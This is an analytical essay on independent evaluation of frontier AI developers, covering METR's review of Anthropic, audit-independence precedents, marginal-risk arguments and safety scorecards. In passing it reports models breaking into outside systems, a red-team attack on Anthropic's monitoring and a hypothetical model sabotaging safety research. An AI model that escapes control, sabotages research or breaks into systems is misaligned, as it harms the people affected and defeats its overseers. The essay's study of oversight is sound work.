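On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page statement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised four layers of control, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026):

- internal controls on what its models can do and how they behave
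- an internal team to make sure the controls work
- assessments of the controls by an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board to receive the results and see that the company fixes any problems

Mascellino reports that the accord is voluntary (*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026), although Trump has called it "morally binding". Basu sums up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

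The signatories did not specify how the outside assessments should work, so a company could pick and pay a consultancy, limit what it saw, keep its report private, and still claim to have kept the promise. The board committee is more useful because it gives the assessor somebody to report to besides the executives who hired it.

Evaluators had asked for much more. In September, more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. On October 14, METR also proposed private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and disclosure of any limits on access and any cuts.

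### Can six people check a whole company?

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners permanently inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted by Global Security Mag, thinks the comparison counts against Anthropic. Large banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of practice. He expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents, and he would treat their findings as results from a pilot. Bank examiners also work for a regulator, so a bank cannot dismiss them.

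Krell is right that six people can't read everything. Working full time, they have about 390 working days between them in a quarter. If they spent all that time reading transcripts of the models' work, at one a minute, they would get through about 190,000, or 0.04% of the 481 million that Anthropic searched for security incidents.

Reviewers could learn a good deal from a much smaller random sample, but only about common problems. If they read 3,000 transcripts and found no serious incident, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about one in a thousand contained one. Even then, about 480,000 of the 481 million transcripts could contain a serious incident.

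A small team can do better by looking for weaknesses in the company's safeguards and arguments, because the number of safeguards and arguments does not grow in proportion to the number of transcripts. In March 2026 a single METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. The team can also ask the company's staff where to look. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with a colleague working on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

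A team of six is also large compared with those in earlier reviews. The three investigators of the Hugging Face attack spent a combined total of at most 18 working days at OpenAI's offices. Krell's proposed test, whether Anthropic admits more evaluators as its models become more capable, is sensible.

### Do reviewers and developers come from the same circles?

Critics also object that METR is too close to the people it reviews. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), drawing on New York Post reporting, makes this case from the political right. METR began as part of the Alignment Research Center, then led by Paul Christiano, a former housemate and OpenAI colleague of Amodei. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, had close ties as a student to effective altruism, a movement that looks for ways to do the most good and has long worried about AI. The article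 also points to Anthropic's links with the movement.

The Blaze is openly hostile to effective altruism, and none of these facts shows that METR has softened a finding. They also don't appear to break Anthropic's conflict-of-interest rules, which don't cover old friendships, former colleagues or shared beliefs.

Shared beliefs could bias a reviewer in either direction. People who have feared an AI catastrophe for years might be too quick to see danger, which would make their agreement that a risk is low more convincing. But they might also trust a company whose leaders share their fears, or overlook the same things those leaders do. METR has repeatedly criticised Anthropic's reasoning in public, which is evidence against simple favouritism. But METR has accepted Anthropic's main conclusion each time, and outsiders cannot tell whether a less sympathetic reviewer would have done the same.

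Few people know enough about frontier models to judge these arguments, and many of those people have worked together. Excluding everyone with a connection would leave very few reviewers. A company could instead give the same evidence to a second team with a different background and publish both conclusions. The consultancy Faculty or Hugging Face might fill that role, although Faculty may want more work from AI companies, and Hugging Face has its own commercial interests.

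### When factories stopped choosing their auditors

Since 1996, highly polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Under the usual system, each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who had to visit three times a year, measure the pollution and report to the state regulator. The rules let the regulator disqualify an auditor for cheating and barred firms from auditing the same factory more than three years in a row.

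Auditors still had a strong reason to be lenient, because a factory could hire a different auditor. The price of an audit suggests that many auditors skipped some of the measurements. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the regulator's help. Their trial covered 473 factories and ran for two years, 2009 and 2010. They randomly placed about half of the factories in a new system with four features:

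- **Random assignment:** the researchers assigned each factory an auditor, which it had to use.
- **Central payment:** auditors received a fixed 45,000 rupees per factory from a common fund.
- **Back-checks:** staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Pay for accuracy:** in the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

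The other factories kept the usual system. Late in the second year, the researchers also arranged back-checks at some of them, without warning the auditors.

The usual system was largely corrupt. Auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particles in the air, but back-checks found that only 41% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to pass without looking remarkable, compared with 19% of the back-check readings.

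Across all pollutants, auditors overstated the share of readings within the limit by 29 percentage points in the usual system and by about 5 points in the new one. Audit firms that worked in both systems at the same time reported more pollution in the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

Factories in the new system also polluted less. Six months after the last audits, their average readings were 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of the other factories. This estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group, and capping the highest 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. The reduction was mainly in water pollution and among the worst polluters, while the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, mostly for extreme violations,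 so factories slightly over the limit had less to fear from an honest report.

The trial could not show which feature mattered most, because every factory in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests the incentive helped. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the benefits might fade over a longer period, for instance if the back-checkers began to collude with the auditors.

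### What AI review has and lacks

| Feature | Usual system in Gujarat | New system | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of reviewer | The factory | Random assignment | Anthropic |
| Payment | The factory | A central fund | METR's donors |
| Rechecking | Very little | A random 20% of readings | No routine system |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Higher pay in the second year | Reputation |
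| Consequence of a bad result | Penalties from the regulator | Penalties from the regulator | Mainly public criticism |

Because of how METR is funded, Anthropic cannot get a kinder review by paying for it. In Gujarat, payment by the audited firms was one of the main causes of false reports. But Anthropic can still choose a different reviewer next time. Duflo and colleagues argue that the features of their system support each other. Back-checks alone would be weak, for example, if a reputation for leniency still won an auditor more work. An arrangement with only one of the four features may therefore bring much less than a quarter of the benefit.

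Back-checks would be harder in AI. An inspector can take another sample from a factory chimney, but nobody can measure whether the risk from a model is "low". A second team could still repeat specific parts of a review, such as a count of incidents, a test of the monitoring or an interview about how a safeguard works.

Unannounced checks would also help a small team cover a large company. In Gujarat, an auditor who falsified ten readings had about an 89% chance of having at least one rechecked, assuming each reading was selected independently. METR's six evaluators could likewise pick a few safeguards described in a risk report at random each month and test them without notice. Anthropic's staff would then have a reason to keep every description accurate.

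Random assignment needs a pool of qualified reviewers. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, but only a handful of organisations can examine a frontier developer. Even so, the companies could pay into a common fund by a fixed formula and let an outside body assign the reviewers, so that no company chose or paid its own reviewer. The companies that signed the White House accord have already agreed to meet to set standards, and they could create such a fund without waiting for a law.

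## Can a safety decision be kept separate from competition?

A developer can separate a safety decision from competition on paper by saying how dangerous its own systems are before it mentions its rivals. Anthropic has required this of itself since February 2026, when it also dropped its promise to stop if its safeguards were inadequate. Separation is harder in practice because the same executives weigh both the danger and the competition.

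The best-studied precedent is a 2003 legal settlement that made large US banks separate their stock analysts from their investment bankers. The analysts stopped favouring the banks' clients with positive ratings, but their recommendations became less informative overall.

### Two claims that are easy to confuse

A developer might justify releasing a model by saying that it is safe enough, which is a claim about absolute risk, or that others will build one like it anyway, which is a claim about marginal risk. If only the second claim is true, the developer is releasing a dangerous model because it thinks that holding it back would achieve little.

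An outside reviewer can check the first claim against the developer's own tests and safeguards. To check the second, the reviewer would have to know what rival companies have built and how well they protect it, which a reviewer with access to only one company can't find out. The reviewer would also have to know what those rivals would do if this developer held back, which nobody can observe.

If a developer simply calls a risk "acceptable", readers can't tell whether it means that the model's total risk is low or that the model adds little to the risk from other developers' models. It might use the word for a model with a total risk of 0.1%, or for one with a total risk of 5% that adds only 0.1 percentage points to the danger from everyone else's.

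### How five small risks add up

Suppose five developers each pose a 1% risk of catastrophe per year, and the risks are independent. The chance of a year without a catastrophe is 0.99⁵, or 95.1%, so the combined risk is about 4.9%. If one developer stopped, the combined risk would fall to about 3.9%. Each of the five can therefore truthfully say that it adds less than one percentage point. If all five continue for that reason, the risk stays at 4.9% a year, or about 40% over ten years.

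Marginal risk can be smaller still when a dangerous user can switch between models. Suppose terrorists have a 2% chance each year of succeeding with an AI model's help and no chance without it, and any of five models would be enough. If one developer withdrew its model, the terrorists would use another, so each developer's marginal risk is zero even though the five models together account for the whole 2%.

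The marginal risk argument applies much better to misuse than to misalignment. If a company's own model sabotages its safety research, a rival's equally dangerous model does not reduce the harm. A developer that appeals to marginal risk should therefore say which threats it is referring to.

Risk can also grow over time if developers judge their models against their rivals' models. If two developers take turns releasing a model 10% riskier than the other's latest, each increase looks small, but the risk more than doubles in eight releases.

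Still, marginal risk matters, because a careful developer might make the others safer by continuing to compete. Suppose its example and published research keep the risk from each of the other four developers at 1%, and that risk would rise to 1.5% if it left. Its departure would then increase the combined risk from 4.9% to about 5.9%. This is roughly Anthropic's argument for continuing, and it depends entirely on evidence that the others' risk would rise to 1.5%.

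### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. According to GovAI, the policy initially allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe, but Anthropic later made the exception much broader. From 2024, it could lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protection.

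Anthropic justified the later exception by reasoning that in such a case "the incremental risk from Anthropic would be small", in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. To use the exception, Anthropic would have had to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own systems, and press the US government to regulate.

GovAI explains that before Version 3.0, published on February 24, 2026, Anthropic started with strong future safeguards and could weaken them if rivals did not match them. Anthropic now starts with more modest safeguards and promises to strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

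The new policy lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals' actions, and separately what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse stayed in the first list. Security strong enough to stop foreign states from stealing its models moved to the second, as did the duty to make a strong case for safety once AI can automate AI research. Anthropic says it will promote the industry-wide recommendations but cannot commit to following them alone.

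### How the new rules keep the arguments apart

Anthropic assesses a model's absolute risk in each report and promises to acknowledge when that risk is significant, even if the model's marginal contribution to risk is small.

A further duty applies if Anthropic finds that the industry-wide risk from systems like its own is high, and justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk. It must then publish:

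- how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors
- how that comparison affected its assessment
- what benefits it sees in continuing
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

If marginal risk plays a "major role" in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the report, in addition to the two executives who ordinarily approve it.

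These rules let a reader accept Anthropic's estimate of the danger and still reject its reason for going ahead. But the policy doesn't say how to decide whether the competitive argument played a major or minor role. Executives who wanted to avoid a difficult board vote would have a reason to call it minor.

Competition can also affect a safety decision through the benefits that each report weighs against the risks. Anthropic counts its ability to do safety research among the reasons to stay at the frontier. That benefit depends partly on rivals, because Anthropic's presence matters less if the other leading developers are just as careful.

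The rules will face a hard test only when Anthropic rates a risk as high and wants to go ahead anyway. In August it rated the risks from misalignment and automated research as low, so for those threats it did not need to cite its competitors to justify going ahead.

### What Anthropic promises if rivals behave well

An appendix to Anthropic's policy lists three commitments that depend on competitors. The first two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research.

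| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay if necessary for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | To match or exceed their overall protection, and to delay until it can |
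| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Neither promise to delay covers what may be the most likely situation, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless or secretive. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but that doesn't commit it to pausing.

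The second promise also requires a lot of evidence. Suppose Anthropic has four relevant competitors, all careful, and an 80% chance of getting strong evidence about each. The chance of getting it about all four is 0.8⁴, or 41%. A single competitor that publishes little could therefore release Anthropic from the promise, even if that company's safeguards were excellent.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy, doesn't expect these commitments to do much good or harm. He sees them mainly as a signal of Anthropic's intentions, because companies know little about each other's unreleased models and safeguards. The commitments could still become relevant soon, since METR's November estimate put Anthropic close to the threshold for a highly capable model.

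### How other developers allow for their rivals

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) came out in April of that year. In announcing it, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to do four things first:

- confirm that the risks had really changed
- publicly acknowledge the adjustment
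- conclude that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's

Fortune (2025) described the clause more starkly, reporting that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework remained the foundation of its approach.

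Like Anthropic's old exception, OpenAI's clause starts from the company's own standard, which the company may then lower. The public acknowledgement is valuable because it would show readers when competition had changed the decision. The third condition is weaker because, in the earlier example, all five developers could argue that their 1% made no meaningful difference. A promise to stay safer than a rival also offers little protection if the rival is reckless.

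When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it pointed to stronger protections. That is a claim about absolute risk, so an outsider with enough access could test it without knowing anything about OpenAI's competitors.

Google DeepMind (2025) called security a "collective-action problem" a year before Anthropic used similar reasoning to change its policy. It argued that one company's precautions do much less for society if others don't adopt them. Its framework, last revised in April 2026, still includes this idea. The framework warns that the company's precautions may not be enough, but it is less specific than OpenAI's clause about how Google DeepMind would respond to a careless competitor.

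Under Meta's 2025 framework, a model reaches the critical level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If a rival's model already made the same attack possible, Meta could argue that its own did not uniquely enable it. Meta's model could then fall below the threshold because of the rival's model, and a reader who saw only the rating might think Meta's model was harmless.

### Would it help if one company stopped?

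Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME in an interview quoted by Futurism that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". He said unilateral commitments made little sense when competitors were "blazing ahead".

Karnofsky makes the same case at greater length. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. Anthropic might look needlessly alarmist, and its rivals might find it easier to raise money and hire. He accepts that pausing unilaterally could be right in some future situation, but he can't describe that situation precisely enough to promise a pause in advance.

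Anthropic adds that its thresholds proved harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. It supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act, but evidence like this persuades few people who aren't already worried.

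Karnofsky's strongest argument is that if admitting a model is dangerous would force the company into a ruinous pause, its staff are under great pressure to conclude that the model is safe. He says he felt that pressure, although he doesn't think it led Anthropic to make any unreasonable judgements.

An example with invented numbers shows what the company gained and lost by removing the penalty. Suppose that 100 of 200 models are dangerous, and the company never calls a safe one dangerous. It admits the danger in 30 of the 100 cases when the penalty is a pause, and in 80 when there is no penalty.

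| | Pause required | No pause required |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models the company admits are dangerous | 30 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Chance that a model it calls safe really is safe | 59% | 83% |
| Dangerous models the rule stops | 30 | 0 |

The company's word becomes much more reliable, but it no longer triggers any automatic consequence. Dropping the penalty stops a larger number of dangerous models only if disclosure leads somebody to act in more than 30 of the 80 cases. GovAI doubts that a report admitting unacceptable risk while still defending the release would cause as much alarm as a pause, but it also doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. If the old promise would have stopped only five models, disclosure would do better if it led somebody to act in six of the 80 cases.

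### The price of a broken promise

Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic should not pause just because it once said it would. He also thinks Anthropic was right to announce the change openly, well before it had to choose between the promise and a release. But he objects that people had relied on the promise, and that breaking it makes them less likely to trust the next one. Governments and rival companies may need that trust to agree on a common slowdown.

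He also notices that the old exception let Anthropic follow a careless rival across a dangerous threshold, while the new policy allows it to cross first. If Anthropic does cross first, the argument that "others will do it anyway" rests on a prediction about its rivals, who can then use the same excuse.

Karnofsky concedes that Anthropic let people think it was more firmly bound than it was. But he rejects the idea that loosening a commitment is bad in itself, and wants critics to judge whether the new rules are better. His point is reasonable for rules that turn out not to work, but less convincing for a promise meant to hold when it became hard to keep, since that is when a company is most likely to find good reasons for changing it.

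Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, says Anthropic used a "veneer of safety" in its marketing and dropped it once it no longer served the company's interests. She calls the new policy "a strategic announcement to show that they're open for business". She also thinks Anthropic has always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on present harms such as chatbot errors.

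Her supporters could point to the timing. Futurism notes that on the day Anthropic published the policy, Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, reportedly threatened to cut off the company, which had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, unless it loosened its restrictions on military use. But that dispute was about mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, which the scaling policy does not govern, and Karnofsky had been pushing for the change since February 2025. Politics did play a part, since Anthropic listed an "anti-regulatory political climate" among its reasons, but that does not show that it rewrote the policy to please the Pentagon.

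GovAI's view went from rather negative to more positive, largely because of the new risk reports. It still worries that other developers will copy the weaker promises without the extra disclosure. It also suggests inexpensive commitments that Anthropic could have made alone, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals.

### Did the race to the top work?

Dario Amodei has long argued for a "race to the top", in which one company adopts a good safety practice and competitive pressure leads others to match it. Customers may prefer the safer product, researchers may prefer to work for the company that makes it, and regulators may ask rivals why they don't do the same. On this view, a developer has to stay near the frontier for its example to influence rivals.

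There is some evidence that one company's safety measures can spread to its competitors. Anthropic published the first frontier safety policy in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones. Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so "within a few months". Some companies also began using filters against biological misuse similar to Anthropic's, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union drew on these policies when they wrote their rules.

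However, governments were also pressing for such policies by the time Google DeepMind introduced its framework. The company dates the first version to May 17, 2024, eight months after Anthropic's. At a summit in Seoul that month, 16 companies promised to publish such policies, and some might have done so without Anthropic's example.

The practices that spread, such as publishing a policy or filtering questions about pathogens, were also relatively cheap, and a company could adopt them without falling behind its competitors. Protecting models from the best-equipped states is much more expensive, and Anthropic cites a study by RAND, a research organisation, which found that the highest level of such security is "currently not possible". The race to the top did not produce that level of protection. When Anthropic moved its stronger security measures into the industry-wide recommendations, it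 in effect admitted that its example would not be enough.

The third commitment in its appendix fits this pattern because it covers only affordable safeguards and never requires a delay. Under such a rule, companies are likely to copy each other's affordable improvements and leave the expensive ones to governments.

### From "others will do it" to a rule for everyone

If restraint by one company achieves little, the natural alternative is a rule that binds every company. GovAI pointed out in early 2026 that, by Anthropic's own logic, the company should have been campaigning harder for regulation. Amodei's September call for an industry-wide slowdown was a step toward that.

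In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed a law requiring risk assessments and outside testing at frontier developers, with evaluators working inside them. The government could block risky training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

The essay presents competition as a reason for common rules, whereas Kaplan had presented it as a reason for Anthropic not to stop. The two positions are consistent, because a company can believe both that everyone should slow down and that slowing down alone would be pointless. So outsiders can learn little from Amodei's call about what Anthropic will do if Congress doesn't act. The acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic was still under way in late October, several weeks after he first called for a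 slowdown.

Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic wanted rules that would protect it from competitors. Large companies do often benefit from expensive rules. A compliance bill of $20 million a year would be 0.1% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in sales and 20% for one with $100 million.

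Whether the charge is fair depends on whom the rules would cover. Anthropic's policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary burdens, and a law limited to frontier developers would mostly bind Anthropic and its largest rivals. The waiting period could even hurt the leading company, because if only models much stronger than existing ones had to wait, a company with a six-month lead could lose up to three months of it each time. A rule that required every newcomer to get a licence, however weak its models, would deserve more suspicion.

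### Do warnings help to sell shares?

Critics also suspect that AI companies talk about danger because it makes their products sound powerful. Anthropic has raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, and has confidentially filed draft papers with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a step towards selling shares to the public. Some investors who are told that a company's next model could transform the world or destroy it will focus mainly on the first possibility.

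The charge that Anthropic advertises itself with warnings is hard to reconcile, at least in its simplest form, with Khlaaf's view that the company dropped its cautious image to attract business. Both could be true for different audiences, since a hospital may want reassurance while an investor may want evidence that the technology is powerful. But if a theory explains both cautious and reckless behaviour as marketing, neither kind of behaviour can test it.

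Warnings can also hurt the company that issues them, because they invite regulation and lawsuits and may frighten customers. More importantly, a company can profit from a warning that is true. A drug company that warns of an epidemic may hope to sell vaccines, but people should still check whether there is an epidemic.

Outsiders can learn more from what the company accepts against its commercial interests. A sincere developer and a cynical one might both warn of disaster, but they are more likely to differ on whether to accept a rule that would delay their best model by three months, or publish a high estimate of the risk they pose just before a share sale.

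### How Wall Street built a wall

Banks faced a similar conflict in the 1990s. Their investment bankers earned fees by helping companies sell shares, while their analysts advised the public on whether to buy those shares. If an analyst recommended selling a company's shares, the bank could lose that company as a client.

*Securities Research* (2012), a review by the US Government Accountability Office, describes investigators' allegations that bankers evaluated analysts' performance, influenced their pay and implicitly promised prospective clients favourable coverage. In April 2003, ten firms agreed to a settlement worth more than $1.4 billion, and two more settled in 2004.

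The firms had to physically separate their research and investment banking departments and restrict communication between them. They could no longer base analysts' pay on investment banking revenue or on bankers' opinions, and bankers lost any say in which companies analysts covered. Analysts could no longer help to win banking clients. For several years, the firms also had to give customers research from independent companies. Industry regulators introduced similar rules for other firms.

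*Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009) compared analysts' recommendations before and after the reforms, from November 2000 to December 2004. Before the reforms, analysts were more likely to recommend a stock if their bank had recently helped the company sell shares. Afterwards, they were not, but analysts with such ties were still reluctant to issue negative recommendations.

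The wall made analysts less biased, but their recommendations became less informative overall. Positive recommendations became rarer and more informative, while neutral and negative ones became more common and less informative.

One possible reason is that many firms replaced a five-point rating scale with a three-point one, so their analysts could no longer distinguish "strong buy" from "buy". Negative ratings may also have become less informative because they were no longer rare. If an analyst tells investors to sell only two stocks in 100, those two companies are probably in serious trouble, but if the figure rises to 15, many of them are merely mediocre.

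### Did the wall work?

The GAO reviewed ten studies of the reforms, including the one by Kadan and colleagues.

| Question | What the studies found |
|---|---|
| Did recommendations become less optimistic? | Yes, in five of six studies |
| Did investors find them more informative? | Yes in one of four studies, and less or equally informative in three |
| Did they become more profitable to follow? | Yes in one of three studies, and generally not in two |
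| Were earnings forecasts more accurate? | Mixed: one study found less upward bias, and another found that bank analysts lost accuracy compared with others |

The reforms can't explain all of the drop in optimism. The ratio of "buy" to "sell" recommendations fell from 35 to 1 at its peak to 3 to 1 by June 2003, but the proportion of "buy" recommendations had begun to fall in mid-2000, about two years before the first of the new rules. Share prices had crashed in the meantime, which gave analysts good reason to be gloomier. Stronger evidence that the reforms mattered is that "buy" recommendations fell more sharply at the settling firms than elsewhere after one of the rules took effect, because all of the firms had been through the same crash.

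Some investors may not have needed the wall between analysts and investment bankers. Agrawal and Chen (2008), in *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter*, found that share prices and trading reacted as if investors on the whole recognised analysts' conflicts of interest and discounted their advice, even during the bubble. But the GAO cites a study suggesting that biased recommendations had transferred wealth from individual investors to institutions, which could see through the bias. AI safety claims may likewise mislead customers more than specialists, because most customers don't know to look for missing evidence when a developer calls a risk "low".

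The firms mostly followed the rules. Between 2005 and 2010, the industry's own regulator examined the settling firms' compliance 36 times and found deficiencies in eight of those examinations, mostly minor disclosure failures. But one firm admitted that for nearly nine months, the barrier between its departments had failed to block electronic messages.

No barrier could remove the conflict entirely. John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, called the settlement an "uneasy compromise" in an article by Knowledge at Wharton. Analysts and bankers could still talk outside the office, and analysts' pay could still depend on the profits of the whole firm, including its investment bank. That link to profits may help explain why analysts with ties to a company remained reluctant to criticise it.

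According to the SEC's *Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025), the agency agreed in December 2025 to end the settlement's remaining terms, subject to court approval, partly because a 2015 industry rule covers the same conflicts. Commissioner Mark Uyeda welcomed the end of "outdated and costly requirements" in his *Statement On The Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025).

### What a wall inside an AI company would need

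Anthropic's policy separates two parts of a document, whereas the banks had to separate two groups of people. A developer copying the banks would have one team estimate the absolute risk without seeing launch plans or information about rivals, and another team make the competitive argument. The company would finalize the risk estimate before executives read the competitive argument, and nobody responsible for the launch would set the risk team's pay.

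The assessors would still need to talk to the engineers who built the model, just as analysts still had to understand the companies they covered. The assessors would probably still own shares in their employer too, so the banks' experience suggests that they would remain somewhat reluctant to deliver bad news.

Anthropic's words "very low" and "low" could cover a wide range of probabilities, much as a three-point scale hid differences between stocks. A numerical range, such as 0.1% to 1% a year, would be uncertain, but readers could see when it changed. It would be harder to check than a stock recommendation, which readers can compare with the share price a year later, so they would have to judge it by the evidence behind it.

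A developer could write: "We estimate that our systems pose a 1% risk of catastrophe this year. We think this is too high. We are continuing because we believe our rivals would be more dangerous without us." A reviewer could check the risk estimate against the company's own evidence, and governments could ask rivals about the claim made about them.

Few companies would volunteer the first two sentences, since customers and courts might punish them for it. They might be more willing to give a confidential estimate to an outside body that published only the combined risk. In the earlier example, the public would learn that the total risk was 4.9% a year, and no developer could rebut that figure by saying its own share was small.

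## Do developers keep the safety commitments they publish?

The largest developers keep most of the safety commitments that are easy to keep and easy to check, though sometimes weeks late, and they have kept a few that are hard to keep. But they have repeatedly weakened their most demanding commitments, such as pledges to pause development, before those commitments could force them to stop.

Nobody knows what share of their safety commitments developers keep. Researchers have produced several scorecards, but these rely mainly on what the companies publish. Individual cases are not a fair sample either, because most became known only after something went wrong or somebody complained.

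### What the scorecards measure

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* tests this most directly. It split the eight commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators. The researchers searched the public documents of 16 companies for evidence up to the end of 2024. Apple, one of the 16, had signed that year. Two researchers scored every company separately, agreed on 76% of the scores, and settled the rest by discussion with their colleagues. The average company satisfied 53% of the indicators, OpenAI 83% and Apple 13%.

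A company got a point if it had published evidence of an action. But only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, so a company could keep its commitments and still score badly. On protecting model weights, the files that make up a trained model, the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. Some of them may have good security but avoid publishing details that could help thieves.

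Scores can also be too generous. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated images and audio, partly because those that made neither passed automatically. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although the researchers noted that encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

Suppose one company carries out 27 of the 30 actions but documents only 15, while another carries out 18 and documents them all. The more diligent company scores 50% and the other 60%. The researchers recommended that companies report what they have done about each commitment six months after making it. Anthropic has a page that lists what it has done, such as offering rewards to people who find weaknesses in its filters, but the page is still the company's own account.

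SaferAI, a non-profit specialising in AI risk management, rates the content of developers' promises. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frontier safety policies on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, for a version of its policy that it has since replaced. A company that adopted the best provision among the twelve policies on every criterion would have scored 51%. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped the Emirati company G42 write its policy, which came third.

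These ratings don't measure whether a company follows its policy. A developer that made detailed promises and broke them all could score well, and a careful developer with a short policy would score badly.

The broadest scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, from test results to whistleblowing rules, and decided for themselves how much weight to give each. The institute says it cannot verify the companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also campaigns on AI risk. Two of the indicators are whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence for now, and a company could refuse both without breaking any promise.

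| Developer | White House commitments met, on public evidence to the end of 2024 | Strength of published safety policy, 2025 | Overall safety grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Google DeepMind | 77% (Google) | 20% | C |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |

OpenAI's scores of 83% and 33% are compatible because they measure different things. The White House asked for fairly basic steps, such as reporting what a model can do, while SaferAI compared the company's policy with standards that older industries took decades to develop. Of the three scorecards, only the White House study was designed to check whether companies had kept particular promises, and its evidence is now almost two years old. The institute's grades are more recent, but they use evidence only up to June 3, 2026, about seven weeks before OpenAI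 disclosed the attack on Hugging Face.

### Promises kept at a cost

We learn the most about a company when it keeps a promise it could have profited from breaking. OpenAI promised to reduce severe risks before releasing a model, and it appears to have kept that promise by delaying GPT-6 Astra, though for less than a month. Outsiders can confirm the delay, but OpenAI itself decided when the protections were good enough.

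According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its model because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and forfeited the contract as a result. A company that cared only about revenue would probably have agreed to the Pentagon's terms.

It is harder to tell whether customers respect those limits. When reporters asked Dario Amodei about Anthropic's possible role in a military strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he did not know how the system had been used, but maintained that the use did not cross the company's red lines, because a human had made the final decision. Anthropic can keep its promise not to sell its systems for certain uses and still not know what a customer does with them.

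Developers sometimes take burdensome safety steps that they had not promised to take. After its models broke into outside systems, Anthropic paused the riskier parts of reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks while it built a new monitor. The pause is evidence that the company was cautious, but only weak evidence about whether it keeps its promises, since Anthropic presented the pause as a response to the incidents.

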